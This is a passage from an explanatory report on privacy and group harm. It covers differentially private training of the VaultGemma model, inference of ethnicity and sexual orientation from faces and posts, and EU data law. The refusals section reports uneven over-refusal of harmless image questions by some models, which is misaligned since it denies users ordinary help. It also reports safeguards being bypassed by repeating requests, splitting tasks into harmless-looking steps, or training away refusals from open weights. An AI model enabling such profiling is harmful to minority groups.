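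The data holder also has to make assumptions about the data, and wrong assumptions can weaken the protection. The hospital in the attribute-privacy example assumed that A/A patients take 3 mg on average. If they really take 2 mg, the two possible averages differ by 1.2 mg instead of 0.8 mg. The noise that the hospital chose for ε = 1 then gives a weaker guarantee of ε = 1.5, so a published figure could be up to 4.5 times as likely under one average as under the other, instead of 2.7 times. Two releases that each satisfy Pufferfish privacy can also reveal the secret when combined, unlike two differentially private releases.

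What is kept secret also depends on who decides. A company has a commercial reason to hide its customers' incomes from competitors, but it may have no reason to hide a pattern that helps it charge those customers more. It could publish a model that meets a strict standard of attribute privacy and use the same model to set its prices.

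## VaultGemma, a language model trained entirely under differential privacy

Unlike a dosing model, which predicts one number for one patient, a language model learns general knowledge from an enormous amount of text, and some of that knowledge could help a user harm people who have no connection to the text. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained from start to finish under differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters (the weights in its neural network), and anyone who accepts Google's licence can download it.

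VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word across most of the text it will ever process. Developers often apply differential privacy only during *fine-tuning*, a later, shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's notes. In the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee does not cover anything the model memorised before fine-tuning.

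### Training on 13 trillion tokens

Google trained VaultGemma on the same text as Gemma 2, an earlier model trained without differential privacy. The text has 13 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), mostly in English, from web pages, code and scientific articles. Google split long documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens and packed short ones together to fill a sequence.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from δ, one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. There are about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences. A δ above that level would permit publishing a random sequence.

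The training program updated the weights 100,000 times. For each update it drew about 518,000 sequences at random, so it used each sequence about four times on average. DP-SGD limits how much each sequence can contribute to an update and adds the same amount of noise whatever the batch size. Doubling the batch therefore halves the noise in the averaged update, which is why private training needs such large batches.

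A rough calculation shows how the noise hides one sequence. For any one combination of changes to the weights, the noise added at each update has a standard deviation of 0.61 times the limit on a single sequence's contribution to that update. If the updates simply added up, the noise over all of training would have a standard deviation of about 194 times that limit, while one sequence, used four times, could contribute only about 4 times the limit.

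### Test scores and memorisation

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, alongside the scores expected from guessing.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Guessing |
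|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | About 0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 50 |

The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Relative to Gemma 3, VaultGemma does worst on TriviaQA, where a correct answer usually requires one particular fact. Its score there is little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's. Private training may not account for the whole gap, because Google changed its training data and methods between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

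The developers also tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training text. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with small differences. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but some in every non-private Gemma model they tested.

### Text that appears more than once

Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", because its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain information relevant to a fact, VaultGemma can generally provide that information.

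Some text appears more than once because Google took more from its better sources. It sampled some documents up to seven times, but documents from most sources fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record, so the group-size bound applies, and seven copies have a combined ε of 7 × 2 = 14.

The combined δ builds up step by step, as in the smoking study. For k copies it is

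δ + e^ε · δ + e^(2ε) · δ + … + e^((k−1)ε) · δ ≤ k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ,

because none of the k terms is larger than the last. For seven copies the result is 7 × e^12 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. This version of the bound is slightly tighter than the one used there.

| Copies of a sequence | Combined ε | Largest change in probability, apart from δ | Combined δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4-fold | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
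| 2 | 4 | 55-fold | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million-fold | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 11 | 22 | 3.6 billion-fold | 0.59 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion-fold | Over 1 |

This bound gives no guarantee for 12 or more copies. The version in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) reduces the δ for seven copies to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, but it gives no guarantee for 13 or more.

Long documents reach this point sooner. An article of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so two copies exceed the bound. The same applies to a person whose name and job appear on a dozen web pages. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where developers know whose data is whose, which is rarely clear for web text.

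A vacuous bound does not prove that the model reveals anything. The group-size bound holds for every differentially private procedure and does not account for how DP-SGD adds noise. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) analyses the training procedure directly and obtains the best possible guarantee for a group of records.

In the rough calculation above, 12 copies could contribute about 49 times the limit, still well below the noise of 194. About 48 copies would match the noise, and 1,000 would reach 21 times the noise. Protection therefore probably weakens gradually instead of ending at the twelfth copy. But no tighter analysis could show that the training hides facts found in many thousands of sequences, because the model can state some of them when asked.

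Google could strengthen the guarantee for copied text by deleting duplicates before training, but the guarantee would still not cover a fact that thousands of authors state in their own words. Much of the knowledge behind group harm is repeated in this way, such as which surnames are common in an ethnic group or how an infection spreads.

### A test with frequently repeated passages

Google's memorisation test sampled evenly from each source, so most of its million passages had probably appeared only once or a few times. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 study by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, used passages that a model was more likely to have memorised. It tested about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. It excluded passages that have several possible continuations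 or merely repeat themselves.

VaultGemma continued 7.6 percent of these passages exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model trained on the same mixture of text. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size but was trained differently, continued 10.7 percent. Private training seems to have reduced memorisation of common passages by about 30 percent, although Gemma 2's larger size could account for some of the difference.

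Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check whether, or how often, it contained each passage. A model can also sometimes complete a passage it was never trained on. Even so, the result fits the calculation for repeated text. As Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, it does not contradict Google's guarantee, because that guarantee is weakest for frequent text.

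### Facts too rare to learn

The same noise could make a private model safer if a dangerous capability depends on only a few sources. Suppose only three papers describe a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, and each fills ten sequences. Even if all 30 sequences pulled in exactly the same direction, they would contribute about 122 times the limit, compared with noise of 194 times the limit. VaultGemma would probably not learn the technique from them.

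Experiments support this. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. They used another language model to split each generated article into claims and check them against the real article. On scientific topics, it classified 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims as supported, compared with 50.3 percent of Gemma 2 2B's. The figures were 43.2 and 49.4 percent on topics in AI, and 22.0 and 28.7 percent on a random sample of older articles.

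Gemma 2 2B has more than twice as many parameters, which probably explains part of the gap, but VaultGemma also did worse than Gemma 3 1B in all three comparisons. On the scientific topics, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, even though Wikipedia had none of those articles when OpenAI trained GPT-2. VaultGemma had probably trained on them and gained little from it.

VaultGemma's wrong claims are *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Ramesh and colleagues found in fine-tuning experiments that differential privacy spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. A model that has failed to learn a fact may therefore invent one. Invented details would make instructions for a weapon less useful, but they would also mislead a patient who asks about a rare disease.

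Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up countries and capitals to find out how often a fact must appear before a model trained under differential privacy learns it. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, GPT-2 with ordinary pretraining learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts. GPT-2 trained from random weights did worse.

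These thresholds do not apply directly to VaultGemma. The made-up facts filled only 580 sentences per pass, so the experiment's batches had to be far smaller than Google's 518,000 sequences and could not average out the noise as well. VaultGemma learned a good deal at ε = 2, a stricter setting than any in the experiment.

A larger experiment also suggests a threshold in the hundreds. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 200,000 records containing facts the models could not already know. One dataset described fictional creatures, and the other consisted of news published after the models' original training. For each dataset, they trained one model under differential privacy to write artificial text, trained a fresh copy of the same model on that text, and tested the copy with questions.

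When facts about the creatures appeared in about 200 records, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 96.4 percent of questions about them correctly after training on the real text. After training on private artificial text, it answered 13.7 percent correctly at ε = 100 and 3.9 percent at ε = 10. It answered 92.5 percent correctly after training on artificial text made without privacy, so privacy caused most of the loss. Training the model privately on the real text worked only slightly better than training it on private artificial text. For the news, private artificial text began to help only with facts that appeared in about 600 records.

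The private text still resembled the originals in style and subject but had lost most of the facts. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because names and numbers are harder for a model to predict than ordinary words. Words that are hard to predict produce large gradients, which are the ones that DP-SGD shrinks.

Liu and colleagues regard this loss as a problem to solve, not a safety benefit. They argue that a fact found in hundreds or thousands of independent records is knowledge about a population, which no reasonable use of differential privacy should erase. They call closing the gap the central open problem in their field and built their benchmark to speed that work. If they succeed, private models will learn such facts much more reliably, including any that are dangerous.

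A threshold of several hundred records would also exclude less than it may seem. In VaultGemma's training data, 600 sequences are about one in every 21 million sequences. Standard textbook biology probably appears far more often than that, and a capability that combines widely published facts does not depend on any rare source.

A user who obtains the three papers can also get around the protection easily. VaultGemma's weights are public, so the user could fine-tune it on the papers without differential privacy. The user could also paste the papers into a model that accepts inputs longer than VaultGemma's 1,024 tokens. The noise applies regardless of subject, so it is as likely to remove knowledge of a rare treatment as of a rare weapon.

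### Whether the gap would last

How long private models will remain less knowledgeable depends on how well private training scales. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained the language model BERT at seven sizes, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, with different amounts of noise, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the length of training, and the noise relative to the batch size. Google used a refined version of this method to plan VaultGemma and predicted the final error to within 1 percent.

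The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one with the same computing budget. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best non-private one has about 10 billion. Private training needs the remaining computing power for larger batches and longer training runs.

VaultGemma shows how much extra computation private training can require. It was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20 for non-private training. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations could have trained a non-private model of about 50 billion parameters.

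More computing power alone does not remove the gap. McKenna and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, it hardly reduces the error unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and ε = 1, that point comes at about 10²⁰ operations, with a 114-million-parameter model. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

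Part of the difficulty is that noise grows with network width. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that making each layer four times as wide roughly doubles the strength of its noise, while the limit on each example's influence stays the same. As a result, the usual method of tuning training settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one fails under differential privacy.

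Wang and colleagues propose adjusting the small model so that its ratio of noise to signal matches the large model's. The settings can then be transferred to the large model, although its noise stays the same. They tested the method only on small models, including GPT-2. It would make larger private models cheaper to develop, but those models would still need extra data.

These results suggest that private models will lag behind non-private ones for some time. Developers can still collect more data, buy more computing power or choose a larger ε, so the results don't suggest a fixed limit on what a private model can learn. If the lag stayed at about five years, differential privacy would delay a dangerous capability by roughly that long. The delay could be shorter, since Google's developers believe that further research can steadily narrow the gap.

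### Larger models in 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have released a language model larger than VaultGemma that was pretrained entirely under differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software Google used to train VaultGemma, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, but its example of private pretraining is still VaultGemma. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale, but focused on fine-tuning models with companies' own data.

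This shift makes commercial sense because a company usually has more reason to protect its customers' records than text from the public web. But private fine-tuning leaves the knowledge from ordinary pretraining in place. Ramesh and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on topics from its original training data and found no significant difference between private and non-private fine-tuning. If such a model could already answer dangerous questions, a privacy guarantee for the fine-tuning data would not remove that ability.

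### Filtering the text as well

To make VaultGemma safe, Google used differential privacy and also filtered the training text with the same filters it had used for Gemma 2. According to Google's page describing the model, these filters removed child sexual abuse material at several stages, removed certain personal information and other sensitive data, and screened documents for quality and safety.

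The filter for personal information supports the privacy guarantee because it can remove a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages. The safety filters, by contrast, can remove a document because of its subject, regardless of who wrote it or how many other documents contain the same information. Google still lists harmful content and malicious misuse among the remaining risks and advises developers who build on the model to add their own safeguards.

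Google's published test results for VaultGemma cover general knowledge, reasoning and memorisation, but not dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A model that scores 11 percent on a trivia test is unlikely to help much with that. A differentially private model with many more parameters and much more training data might, and it could have the same ε and δ as VaultGemma.

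## Inferring ethnicity, sexuality and other traits from faces and text

A developer can train a model on people who have stated a trait, such as their ethnicity or sexual orientation, and then use it to predict that trait in anyone else. The model can make this prediction from publicly visible information alone, such as a face or a few years of online comments.

### Flagging Uyghurs by their faces

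China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in camps in Xinjiang. In April 2019 Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used face recognition about 500,000 times in one month to check whether people were Uyghur. One supplier, CloudWalk, advertised that its system would alert the police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

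In December 2020, IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, published a 2018 Huawei test report. According to the report, software from the face recognition company Megvii had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm" on Huawei's equipment. Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its systems to target ethnic groups.

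To build such an alarm, a developer needs labelled photographs of some Uyghurs and some other people. The software learns from these photographs how the two sets of faces differ on average. Training under differential privacy would protect the people in the photographs, but not a Uyghur traveller who walks past a police camera.

In October 2019 the US government restricted sales of American technology to Megvii and several other Chinese companies because of their role in Xinjiang. The restrictions could make new systems harder to build, but they did not disable the ones police already had.

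### Sexual orientation from dating photos

People can often guess ethnicity from a face, but sexual orientation is much harder to see, and exposing it can be dangerous. As Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) note in *Physiognomy Revisited*, 66 countries criminalise same-sex sexual activity, and six UN member states can punish it with death.

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study that predicted sexual orientation from 35,326 photographs on a US dating site. All the people were white and had described themselves as gay or straight. The method had three steps:

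1. Run each photograph through an existing neural network for recognising faces, which turns a face into a list of numbers.
2. Fit a model that predicts from these numbers whether the person is gay or straight.
3. Test the model on people whose photographs it has not seen.

When compared using one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model's score was higher for the gay man 81 percent of the time. For women, the figure was 71 percent. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. Human judges who saw a single photograph of each person were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

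In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang stress that they used standard tools and public data. They add that the model did about as well on a separate sample of Facebook pictures. Critics quoted in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* object that the selection procedure gave the researchers too much discretion over which users to keep.

An independent replication, Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019), found a weaker effect for men and a stronger one for women. It used 20,910 photographs from dating sites, not limited to one race or country, and reported an accuracy of 68 percent for men and 77 percent for women.

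### Face shape or grooming

Wang and Kosinski also trained a model on only the shape and position of facial features. It still distinguished gay from straight people, and they linked this to a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that many of the differences were superficial. In composites of the dating photos, the average straight woman appeared to wear eyeshadow. Straight people of both sexes were less likely than gay people to wear glasses. Even the apparent shape of a chin or forehead depends on the camera angle.

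These critics also surveyed people about their habits and appearance. According to Leuner, answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with 70 percent accuracy, about as well as Wang and Kosinski's model did from one photograph.

Leuner's tests give each side some support. A model trained on photographs so blurred that little remained except the main colours was right for 63 percent of men and 72 percent of women, only about 5 points below the model that used the whole face, and bone structure can hardly explain that result. But Leuner found no link between sexual orientation and head angle, and the models still worked after he accounted for glasses and facial hair. Their predictions also stayed the same when people changed their make-up, glasses and pose to fit a stereotype, although he tested this only on portraits of the critics.

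A second replication, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), identifies how people present themselves as a source of the signal. Kosinski and Wang now accept that grooming played a part, since the lesbians in their photographs tended to wear less eye make-up and the straight men more often wore baseball caps.

Whether a model relies on facial structure or on grooming and dress affects where it would work. A model that relies on the make-up and hats in American dating profiles may fail on passport photographs, or in a country with different fashions. People who post their own pictures face much the same risk whether the model infers the trait from their jaw or from their hat.

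### How a classifier that is often wrong does harm

Leuner reports an objection by the statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-authors. Gay people are a minority, so unless a classifier is extremely accurate, most of the people it flags in the general population will be straight.

Kosinski and Wang answer with an example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Their model uses five photographs of each man to rank the group by estimated probability of being gay. The table shows which men it would flag.

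| Men flagged | Gay | Straight | Share of all gay men found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 13 percent |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 33 percent |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 67 percent |
| 100 chosen at random | 7 | 93 | 10 percent |

Suppose the police in a country that punishes homosexuality interrogate the classifier's top 100. Of these men, 53 are straight, and the classifier misses 23 gay men, so it makes 76 errors in total. Calling every man straight would be more accurate, with 70 errors, but would not lead the police to anyone. With the classifier, they find two-thirds of the gay men by interrogating a tenth of the population.

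A classifier much weaker than Wang and Kosinski's would still help someone trying to identify gay men. If Leuner's 68 percent for men uses the same measure as Wang and Kosinski's figures, and the scores follow bell curves, about 17 of the 100 highest-scoring men would be gay, two and a half times as many as in a random sample of 100.

Gelman's objection would deter a user harmed by its own mistakes, such as a company that could lose customers by insulting them, but not a government willing to interrogate 53 straight men. The straight men wrongly identified as gay become victims too, and gay men who escape detection may still live in fear of it.

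### Guessing traits from ordinary posts

Language models can make similar predictions from text without special training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe *Beyond Memorization* as the first comprehensive study of this ability. In one of their examples, somebody complains online about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

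Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight traits by hand. They then asked nine language models to infer the same traits from each person's comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and place of birth (92.7 percent) and worst on education (67.8 percent) and income (62.5 percent). It scored 86.2 percent on location, where it had to name the place itself.

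The labels came from people reading the same comments, so the test measures how well GPT-4 matched careful readers, who might themselves be wrong. Unlike GPT-4, the readers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. Their work took about 112 hours, and GPT-4 was about 240 times faster, so it would take about half an hour.

Removing obvious clues reduced accuracy less than one might expect. After Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete places, names, dates, ages and organisations from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, often from slang or context. Deletion cut accuracy from 85 to 44 percent for the traits that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69 to 62 percent for the hardest, because the text had never stated those traits directly.

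### Politics, names and identities

Later studies extended these tests to more sensitive traits and much longer histories. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats, using only what they had written in communities about subjects other than politics. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored about 0.80 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Discussions of religion, economics and science revealed more about users' politics than discussions of sport and fashion. Some of the most useful words, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", had no obvious political meaning.

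One comment often reveals little. The model scored 0.61 when it judged each user's writing in a single community, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident judgements. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan communities, so people with weaker views would probably be harder to classify.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o. The system turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts and looks up the facts relevant to each trait. It correctly inferred 84.6 percent of the ages and sexes of 208 real Reddit users. Giving the model all of a person's posts at once was more accurate, at 92.1 percent, but failed for seven users whose histories were too long.

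The network traces each guess to particular posts, typically about 3 percent of a person's history. Given only these posts, the model could still infer the trait 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random posts. A user could therefore reduce the risk by deleting a few posts instead of a whole account, but an attacker could also use the network to find the most revealing posts.

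A name may be enough to infer a person's ethnicity or religion. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) uses language models to infer race, religious sect and caste from names and places, without the census tables that the usual method (BISG) requires. It presents this as a tool for research, for example on political representation, in countries that publish no such tables. A government in one of those countries could use it to find members of a religious minority.

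An attacker who knows a few of a person's traits may be able to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that summarises someone's posts into a profile and then searches the web for a match. They tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing names and links from their profiles. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process. All these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

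A government could combine the two methods, first selecting accounts that seem to belong to members of a minority, which harms the group, and then looking for the owners' names, which exposes individual members.

### What private training would change

Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the test comments and found almost no memorisation beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. The user includes the person's comments in the request to the model, and a privacy guarantee for the training data does not cover that request. The model supplies only general knowledge, such as that hook turns are typical of Melbourne. Private training can make a model less knowledgeable, as VaultGemma shows, but it tends to preserve facts that many documents repeat.

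Private training can also make a model's errors less equal across groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the darker faces. In a similar test on tweets, it reduced accuracy most for African-American English, which made up only 1,000 of the 61,000 examples.

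To find out why, they trained models on handwritten digits, keeping only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97 percent of the 8s and 99 percent of the 2s. A model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 recognised 77 percent of the 8s and 98 percent of the 2s.

Both parts of DP-SGD, shortening gradients and adding noise, contribute to this gap. A random batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s but about 28 of each other digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s was about 12 units long, while those for the common digits were below 3. DP-SGD shortened every gradient to at most 1 unit, so it shortened the gradients for the 8s the most. This alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93 percent. The noise caused the rest of the drop, because it obscures the combined signal from two or three shortened gradients more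 than that from 28.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by 7 points for common classes and 68 points for a rare one. But on two standard datasets about people, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. The result also depends on the type of model and on how complicated each group's data are.

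The same ε sets the same upper limit on privacy loss for everyone, but an attacker may get closer to that limit for some groups than for others. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably an attacker could tell whether an image of a digit was in the training data. The gap between the most and least exposed digits was 4.9 points with ordinary training and 3.5 points with DP-SGD. They narrowed the gap further by setting a different gradient limit for each group.

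*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) examined models trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. At ε = 1 and above, Black defendants were more exposed to privacy attacks and received worse predictions. At ε = 0.1, the difference in exposure almost vanished because the models had learned so little about anyone.

Lower accuracy could protect a group that someone wants to target. A model trained with differential privacy on very few Uyghur faces might fail to recognise most Uyghurs. But a developer who wants a working Uyghur alarm can collect more photographs of them, much as Wang and Kosinski used roughly equal numbers of gay and straight people. The police could also choose a model trained without differential privacy. Private training is more likely to harm a group when a well-meaning hospital or bank uses it and the resulting model works badly for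 that group.

### Refusals

Private training leaves a model able to infer these traits, so a provider can instead try to limit when it does so, most commonly by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2023 this did little to limit trait inference from text. Staab and colleagues report that Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of their requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent and Google's 10.7 percent. Upsetting subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence, seem to have triggered many of Google's refusals.

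Staab and colleagues warned all four companies before publishing. Three years later, GPT-4o, accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, still gave Khan and colleagues a prediction for every user they tested. Newer models may refuse more often, but this result shows that a company's general safety training had done little to cover this use.

Models are more likely to refuse when the input is a face. Datta and colleagues showed 150 computer-generated faces to a Google Gemini model and an OpenAI GPT model, and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both consistently refused. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90 percent of the time.

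The same models often complied when asked to make a face "look" gay or straight. Datta and colleagues made eight such requests for each of 1,002 faces, combining the two orientations with four ethnic groups, and tried each request up to five times. Gemini produced a picture almost every time. GPT refused all five attempts for between 17 and 30 percent of requests, depending on the set of faces, and it refused more often when the request included the word "gay". A user could sometimes get around a refusal by repeating the request.

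A separate classifier could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83 to 88 percent of the time, so the refusals had blocked a direct question without removing the association between appearance and orientation. These pictures reflect stereotypes, and a detector trained on them might work poorly on real people, but it could still harm anyone who fit the stereotype.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal report that models pick up signs of a user's identity from wording and change their advice accordingly. The models applied different standards of medical care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants. Refusals are even less likely to catch this use of inferred traits, because nobody asks the model to predict ethnicity and its answer doesn't have to contain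 a prediction.

### False refusals

Models also refuse harmless requests, and do so unevenly. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models refused to answer questions about pictures of people. Four refused at most 2.2 percent of the time for any ethnic group. The table shows the refusal rates of the other two, in percent.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
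| Qwen2-VL | 50.8 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 49.1 | 58.3 |

Some of the refusals were general warnings against judging people by appearance, and others were statements like "I cannot describe this person." Such answers would not help a blind user who wants to know what is in a family photograph, and the user would get these refusals more often if the family were Asian.

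Refusals of written requests also vary with the group a user mentions. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than those about any other religious group, and complied most often with requests about heterosexuals. Extra caution may protect groups that face more abuse, but it may also keep their members from getting help with ordinary tasks.

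### Bans, filters and limits on access

Some companies have gone further than refusals. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw functions of its face analysis service that inferred gender, age and emotional state, and require customers to apply for access to its face recognition tools. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from inferring sensitive attributes about people. Withdrawing a function stops all customers from using it, whereas a ban on certain uses of a general-purpose model works only if the company notices violations.

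A company can run an *output classifier*, a second model that checks each answer and blocks prohibited inferences. When few requests ask for such inferences, the classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests ask for a prohibited inference, and the classifier catches 95 percent of them but also blocks 0.1 percent of ordinary requests. It would stop 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. The company would have to review the blocked requests, or users would have to put up with the mistakes.

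An attacker can also get past models' safeguards by splitting the work into steps that look harmless. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier research in which Li did this to identify six scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work. A request to summarise someone's interests, followed by a web search for papers on a certain subject, looks much like ordinary research.

Limits on requests would slow mass profiling. Profiling 100,000 accounts with Lermen and colleagues' agent would cost $100,000 to $400,000, at $1 to $4 per profile, and a company could hardly miss one customer doing this. But a stalker with a single target would stay under any practical limit. With access rules based on purpose, a company could let a voting-rights researcher infer ethnicity and refuse a landlord, but it would have to verify its customers' identities and trust what they say about their plans.

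All these controls depend on the company running the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without an output classifier or a limit on requests, and can often train away its refusals. Open-weight models are already good enough for some of this work. In the 2023 tests, the largest Llama 2 model inferred 66 percent of the Reddit traits and never refused. Lee and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good home computer, predicted political alignment from single posts on a debating website almost as well as GPT-4o (scores of 0.62 and 0.65). It did less well on Reddit.

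A face classifier is even easier to build, since Wang and Kosinski needed only a standard face recognition network and photographs from public profiles. They conclude that privacy laws and technology cannot fully protect gay people, whose safety will depend on human rights and a tolerant society. This offers little help to people living under a hostile government. Where courts are independent, they can punish people who use such a classifier, even if nobody can take the software away from them. The EU has also banned some forms of biometric categorisation.

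## European law on anonymous data, profiling and biometric inference

The ban on biometric categorisation is part of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which restricts certain uses of AI no matter how well developers protect their training data. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over records about them but does not apply to anonymous data. A pattern that describes a group can therefore fall outside the GDPR until someone applies it to a particular person.

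### Anonymous statistics and models

The GDPR covers *personal data*, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its preamble, reprinted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, excludes anonymous information, "including for statistical or research purposes". The GDPR's rights, such as seeing, correcting or erasing a record, belong to the person the record describes, so nobody can exercise them if that person can't be identified.

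The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains the exemption for anonymous data in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. This risk can differ between holders of the same data, so patient records without names may be personal data for the hospital that wrote them and anonymous for an independent research institute.

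Statistics about a group are not always anonymous. Suppose a company publishes that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of them together earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures knows that the sixth earns €70,000. In another of the board's examples, a manager learns that everyone in a team answered a survey and that nobody gave the company more than 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that each member is critical of the company.

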